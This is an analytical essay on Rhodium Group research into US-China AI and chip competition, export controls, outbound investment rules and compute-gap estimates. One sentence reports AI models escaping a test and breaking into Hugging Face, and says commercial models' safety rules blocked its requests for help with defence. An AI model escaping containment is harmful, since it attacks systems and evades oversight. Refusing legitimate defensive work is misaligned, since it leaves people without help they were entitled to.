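According to Goujon and her colleagues, US controls helped push China to compete differently. Chinese developers could not get enough compute to lead at the frontier, so they made cheap models that run on modest hardware, released the weights and tried to get them adopted everywhere. Beijing's "AI+" plan aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration of the economy by 2027, a target Goujon and her colleagues call vague.

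The chip shortage explains why Chinese models are cheap better than it explains why they are open. Meta, which has no trouble buying Nvidia chips, also releases open-weight models, and it was second only to Alibaba in downloads of them in 2025. Chinese developers wanted to gain ground on the market leaders, as challengers usually do, and their government encouraged them to release open models.

Customers have responded to both qualities. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by sending routine work to Chinese models. A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was later traced to OpenAI models that had escaped a test. Safety rules in commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help, so it contained the attack with a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which it ran on its own machines.

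But a free model earns little, and customers can easily replace it. The authors therefore expect Beijing to use models to sell related products, such as networks, robots, cars and eventually data centres full of Chinese chips. China's factories already make more of these than its consumers can absorb. If enough rich countries shut out Chinese equipment on security grounds, much of that capacity would go unused.

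The authors argue that no single country can do this alone because China's home market is too large. Chinese mobile operators reportedly had to reserve more than 90 per cent of their 5G equipment orders for Huawei and ZTE, and the two companies used that base to win about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7. Even together, the G7+ economies have 700 million 5G subscribers, compared with roughly a billion in China. They would also need customers in countries such as India and Indonesia. By 2030, the rest of the world should have more subscribers than China and the G7+ combined.

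Two shorter papers on Rhodium Group's list of her work, both from the second half of 2026, look at which countries could be those partners. The one on India finds that generous government support has led the country to build AI compute faster than it can use it, and calls India central to the US plan to export AI. But India is an awkward partner. It scores zero on the political half of the alignment scale in *Fighting Hubris*, because its membership of the Quad, a security group with the United States, cancels out its membership of BRICS, which includes China. The other paper concludes that most of the Western Hemisphere cannot compete for factories leaving China, and that costs are rising in Mexico, one of the few countries that can.

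The G7+ is less unified than the index makes it look. Japan and the Netherlands had for years resisted American requests to stop servicing chipmaking equipment in China. Several EU countries have signalled that they will follow China rather than the United States in setting aside part of the 6-gigahertz radio band for mobile networks. Goujon and colleagues concede that harmonious policymaking "is not today's reality". They justify the grouping on the grounds that each member has strong reasons to align, and that it lets them compare futures with and without cooperation among the members.

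That is reasonable for a thought experiment, but it strongly affects the present-day scores. On its own, the United States clearly leads China in only two of the eight layers, cloud infrastructure and applications.

### Two versions of 2035

In the "Winning" scenario, governments cooperate because they fear cyberattacks on networks full of sensors and robots. They adopt common ICTS rules that keep Chinese suppliers out of critical networks, which creates a protected market large enough for allied firms to invest. They buy minerals together and set higher tariffs on China, with an extra layer that applies automatically if Beijing withholds supplies. They also switch from trying to hold Chinese chipmaking at a fixed level to protecting their lead in total compute.

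In "Game Over", Washington threatens its partners with tariffs and loss of technology. They respond by building national clouds and chip plants that are too small to be profitable, and quietly fill the gaps with Chinese equipment. The United States gives up export controls in exchange for minerals. Chinese companies win most 6G contracts in poorer countries and bring their devices and AI models with them.

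| Layer (G7+ to China) | August 2026 | Winning | Game Over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 0.3 to 3.0 | 1.3 to 2.5 | 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Energy | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.8 to 1.6 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 to 0.6 | 3.2 to 0.6 | 2.2 to 1.8 |
| Cloud | 3.1 to 0.9 | 3.4 to 0.6 | 2.6 to 1.4 |
| AI models | 2.7 to 2.7 | 3.4 to 1.8 | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| Connectivity | 2.3 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 1.4 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
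| Devices | 1.2 to 2.6 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 0.7 to 2.8 |
| Applications | 3.1 to 0.8 | 3.5 to 0.5 | 2.6 to 1.3 |

The outcomes are less decisive than the scenario names suggest. China still leads in raw materials and devices when the G7+ has "won", and the G7+ still leads in chips, cloud and applications in "Game Over". The figures are assumptions, not findings. "Game Over" assumes that China's share of advanced chip capacity rises from 7 to 25 per cent and that the memory market is split evenly.

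The paper also contains small inconsistencies. In the main text, China achieves a breakthrough equivalent to extreme ultraviolet lithography in 2035, but the appendix says that the lack of one still holds China back. The three parts of the 2026 connectivity score average 2.6 to 1.3, not the printed 2.3 to 1.7. By the recalculated averages, the G7+ has already reached its "Winning" score in networks.

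Goujon and colleagues write that the two futures "are not predictions, they are a choice". They accept that technology and resources account for part of the difference, and attribute the rest to whether the allies form a coherent policy in time. But the scenarios vary both technology and policy, and much of the technology is outside any government's control. In "Winning", the compute gap grows until cheap Chinese models are no longer good enough to justify the saving. In "Game Over", AI progress never turns an American lead into lasting dominance, and Chinese toolmakers reach parity in everything except advanced lithography. Those technological differences might let a divided West do well in "Winning" and make even a coalition do badly in "Game Over". To show how much cooperation matters, Goujon and colleagues would have had to hold the technology steady and change only the policy.

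"Winning" repeats the 2022 argument that harsh Chinese export bans only speed up the search for other suppliers. The new version is more convincing because it depends on allies sharing the cost. But Beijing does not have to punish every ally at once. *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026), published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, and not written as a reply to Rhodium, points out that steady pressure gives a coalition a reason to stay together, while relief for only some members tempts them to defect. An automatic tariff would be hard to trigger if China cut off Japan's magnet supply while offering Germany a discount.

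## Scenarios for US technology controls and her present role, late 2026

In early December 2026 Goujon was still a director at Rhodium, leading client engagement for the corporate advisory team in its China practice. According to a speaker biography from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry association, she also leads the firm's research on US-China technology competition and has worked with companies in chips, AI and self-driving cars. That autumn the US government introduced two new rules affecting such companies within a month, one on where Americans may invest and the other on who may rent American chips.

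### Treasury's investment proposal

On 22 October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a much wider version of the outbound investment rules that Rhodium had analysed in 2023. Congress had forced the update with a December 2025 law that wrote the programme into statute and extended it to Russia, Iran and other countries, according to Wiseman and Tang's Associated Press report, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud examined the changes in Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, published on 30 October.

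The old rules judged an AI investment by what the system was for and how much compute its developer had used to train it. The proposal drops both tests and bans investment in any AI system, which it defines as anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. The wording on military use that had worried Rhodium's analysts in 2023 therefore no longer matters. Other changes would also affect Rhodium's clients:

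- *Biotechnology.* The ban covers gene sequencing, laboratory automation, brain-computer interfaces and more, mostly without technical thresholds. Goujon and Bouchaud admitted that they had expected Treasury to start by asking only for notifications.
- *Chips.* Treasury would ban deals in high-bandwidth memory and in inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography, and would require notice of deals in any chips the bans miss.
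- *American executives at foreign companies.* They would have to notify Treasury personally of certain deals they knowingly direct. Until now they only had to stay out of banned ones.
- *Companies that move.* Treasury would look at where a company does its main business, whatever its formal headquarters. It had struggled to justify reviewing an American fund's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore.

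The draft ban exempts deals of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, including stock purchases. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) invites comments until 7 December, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* describes the law as narrowly targeted, so much of the ban's breadth is Treasury's choice, and Treasury could narrow it.

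Goujon and Bouchaud nevertheless read the proposal as confirming their expectation that technology competition would put "hard limits" on Trump's deal-making with Beijing. A draft from one department is weak evidence for that, but they had better evidence two weeks later.

### The November rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. BIS could have stopped this by attaching conditions to chip export licences but had not, probably because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. Goujon and Kleinhans had noticed the first signs of a restriction in October 2023, and it arrived three years later.

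BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and it took effect on 19 November. Oddly for a regulator, the agency announced that Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The main provisions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026):

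- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere abroad, will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
- Data centres that already supply such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions.
- Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Customers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
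- Foreign chip plants have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted country falls outside the controls.
- BIS formally repeals the AI Diffusion Framework.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million. An Nvidia A100 scores 4,992, so the threshold equals about 2,400 of them, a small number for a company training large models. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several sites, because BIS adds together the performance of data centres that share work over a network.

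The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see online. This exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and the operator has to know which they are doing. Chinese companies can also still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, another gap that Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

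Suppliers reacted at once, according to Nanos and colleagues. Nvidia reportedly asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop supplying Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Banks paused loans, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Rhodium's 2022 warning about overcautious suppliers applies much better to this episode than to the toolmakers.

### Recursive self-improvement and the two camps

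In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Goujon and Ben Reynolds ask where policy will go next. They put recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI models, at the centre of the debate. They describe it as a spectrum that runs from ordinary tasks AI developers have given to models for years, such as writing code and optimising how chips run, to "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human involved. They think the full version is not yet possible but may be getting close.

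The dispute is over whether the first developer to reach that point gains a decisive lead. If so, a head start of a few months could settle the race, but it would matter much less if the effects spread gradually.

Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls take the first view. They argue that the United States has a short period in which its compute advantage matters most, and that delay would waste it. They also argue that if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify speed limits on AI development, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too, and chip controls are a way to slow China down.

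They can also point to how far behind China is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia is growing faster.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, leads the other camp, which regards recursive self-improvement as one more step in normal AI development. This camp believes that tighter controls speed up China's move to self-reliance and lose the chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that controls protected Huawei from foreign competitors and sent it Chinese customers, and that Huawei's own executives acknowledge this. Lawfare cites Federal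 Reserve researchers who found that the controls also cut American companies' market value by more than $150 billion, and warns that companies with a smaller market do less research.

Both camps' facts can be true, since Huawei can improve quickly because of the controls and still fall further behind Nvidia. Both camps also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the developers who want them.

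Goujon and Reynolds say that each side is practising self-denial. Beijing gives up American chips to build its own industry, advocates of controls give up Chinese revenue and some speed, and their opponents give up tighter controls. The last example is unconvincing because Nvidia sacrifices little by selling more chips.

The note reveals little about Goujon's own views on AI risk. Goujon and Reynolds introduce the safety argument with "If you take their word", and use it to explain why Anthropic wants strict controls. They clearly take full recursive self-improvement seriously as a strategic prospect, and write that the geopolitical stakes rise as it approaches. But that is a judgement about rivalry between states, and it doesn't show whether Goujon expects people to lose control of such systems or would support speed limits.

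### Estimates of the compute gap

Goujon and Reynolds tested the two policies by estimating the compute gap, which is the compute installed in the United States divided by the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American AI compute only through the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, his administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. BIS made those licences possible in January, under conditions that include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026).

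| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

The jump to 17 looks less dramatic when Chinese compute is expressed as a percentage of American compute. Under strict enforcement, Chinese firms would have about 6 per cent as much compute as the United States in 2030 if their chip industry does poorly, and 20 per cent if it does well. Under the transactional policy, the figures would be 20 and 33 per cent. Assuming the American total is the same in every case, US policy and Chinese chip production matter about equally, each changing the result by 13 or 14 percentage points.

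This weakens the case made by Huang's camp. At any given level of Chinese chip production, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with less compute. Controls would have to cause the entire difference between slow and fast growth in Chinese chipmaking just to offset their own effect on compute by 2030.

Huang's camp does have a good reply, though, which is that the ratio counts a rented chip the same as an owned one. Washington can cut off a Chinese company's account with an American cloud provider, but it cannot switch off a Huawei chip in Shenzhen. The two 5s in the table therefore describe quite different situations. (A cut-off would not undo the training of any model that the company had already finished.)

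### How the estimates compare with outside work

Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Rhodium's figures imply a similar share, because if the American total stays fixed, the ratio of American to Chinese compute can double from 6 to 12 only if Chinese firms lose half of theirs.

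The evidence that smuggling happens is strong, but the amount is uncertain. Juniewicz, of the research group Epoch AI, compared customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Part of that mismatch doesn't indicate smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the smuggled total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips.

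Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company data in *Covert Compute*, a report for C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. Kondi found that restricted chips were still getting through, with universities among the buyers.

Renting compute may matter more than smuggling chips from now on. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, put China's remote access at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million as one estimate of all the compute China had in spring 2026, though its author admits to a good deal of guesswork. If the forecast of rented compute was roughly right, the November rule threatens most of the growth that Chinese developers were counting on. Epoch AI's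 *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Chinese companies 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that covers only what they own, not what they rent.

Another think tank, the Institute for Progress, estimated a much larger gap in 2025. It calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, and less than 4 times as much if Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A. These figures cover compute added in a single year, while Rhodium's ratio covers all installed compute and so changes more slowly.

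These numbers all concern how much compute China gets, but the compute gap can also widen because the United States builds more. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that Washington should combine targeted restrictions with steady domestic investment in innovation.

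### Why the authors expect a muddle

Goujon and Reynolds think Washington will probably not commit to either policy. Fear of Chinese retaliation discourages strict enforcement, and the president's technology advisers and friends keep gaining and losing influence. Beijing would meanwhile continue building its own chip industry, so the United States might suffer the drawbacks of the controls without getting their full effect.

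The events of November fit this description. Commerce had reportedly stalled for months over adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. The Singapore-based company had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. After press reports about the delay, Commerce listed it on 23 November with six other Southeast Asian entities. Huang resigned from Nvidia that month and was back in charge by 4 December. Democrats had won the midterm elections, and *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) urged legislators to stop protecting loopholes that China could exploit.

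A muddled policy is a safe forecast, but it leaves clients with a wide range to plan for, because the gap in 2030 could be anywhere from 3 to 17. Goujon and Reynolds are more useful on what Washington should do first. They argue that even the transactional policy requires it to stop smuggling and unregulated remote access, because Chinese firms have little reason to rent chips on American terms while they can get the same chips in those ways. BIS will review licence applications from existing data centres case by case, so its decisions around the February deadline should be an early sign of where policy is heading.
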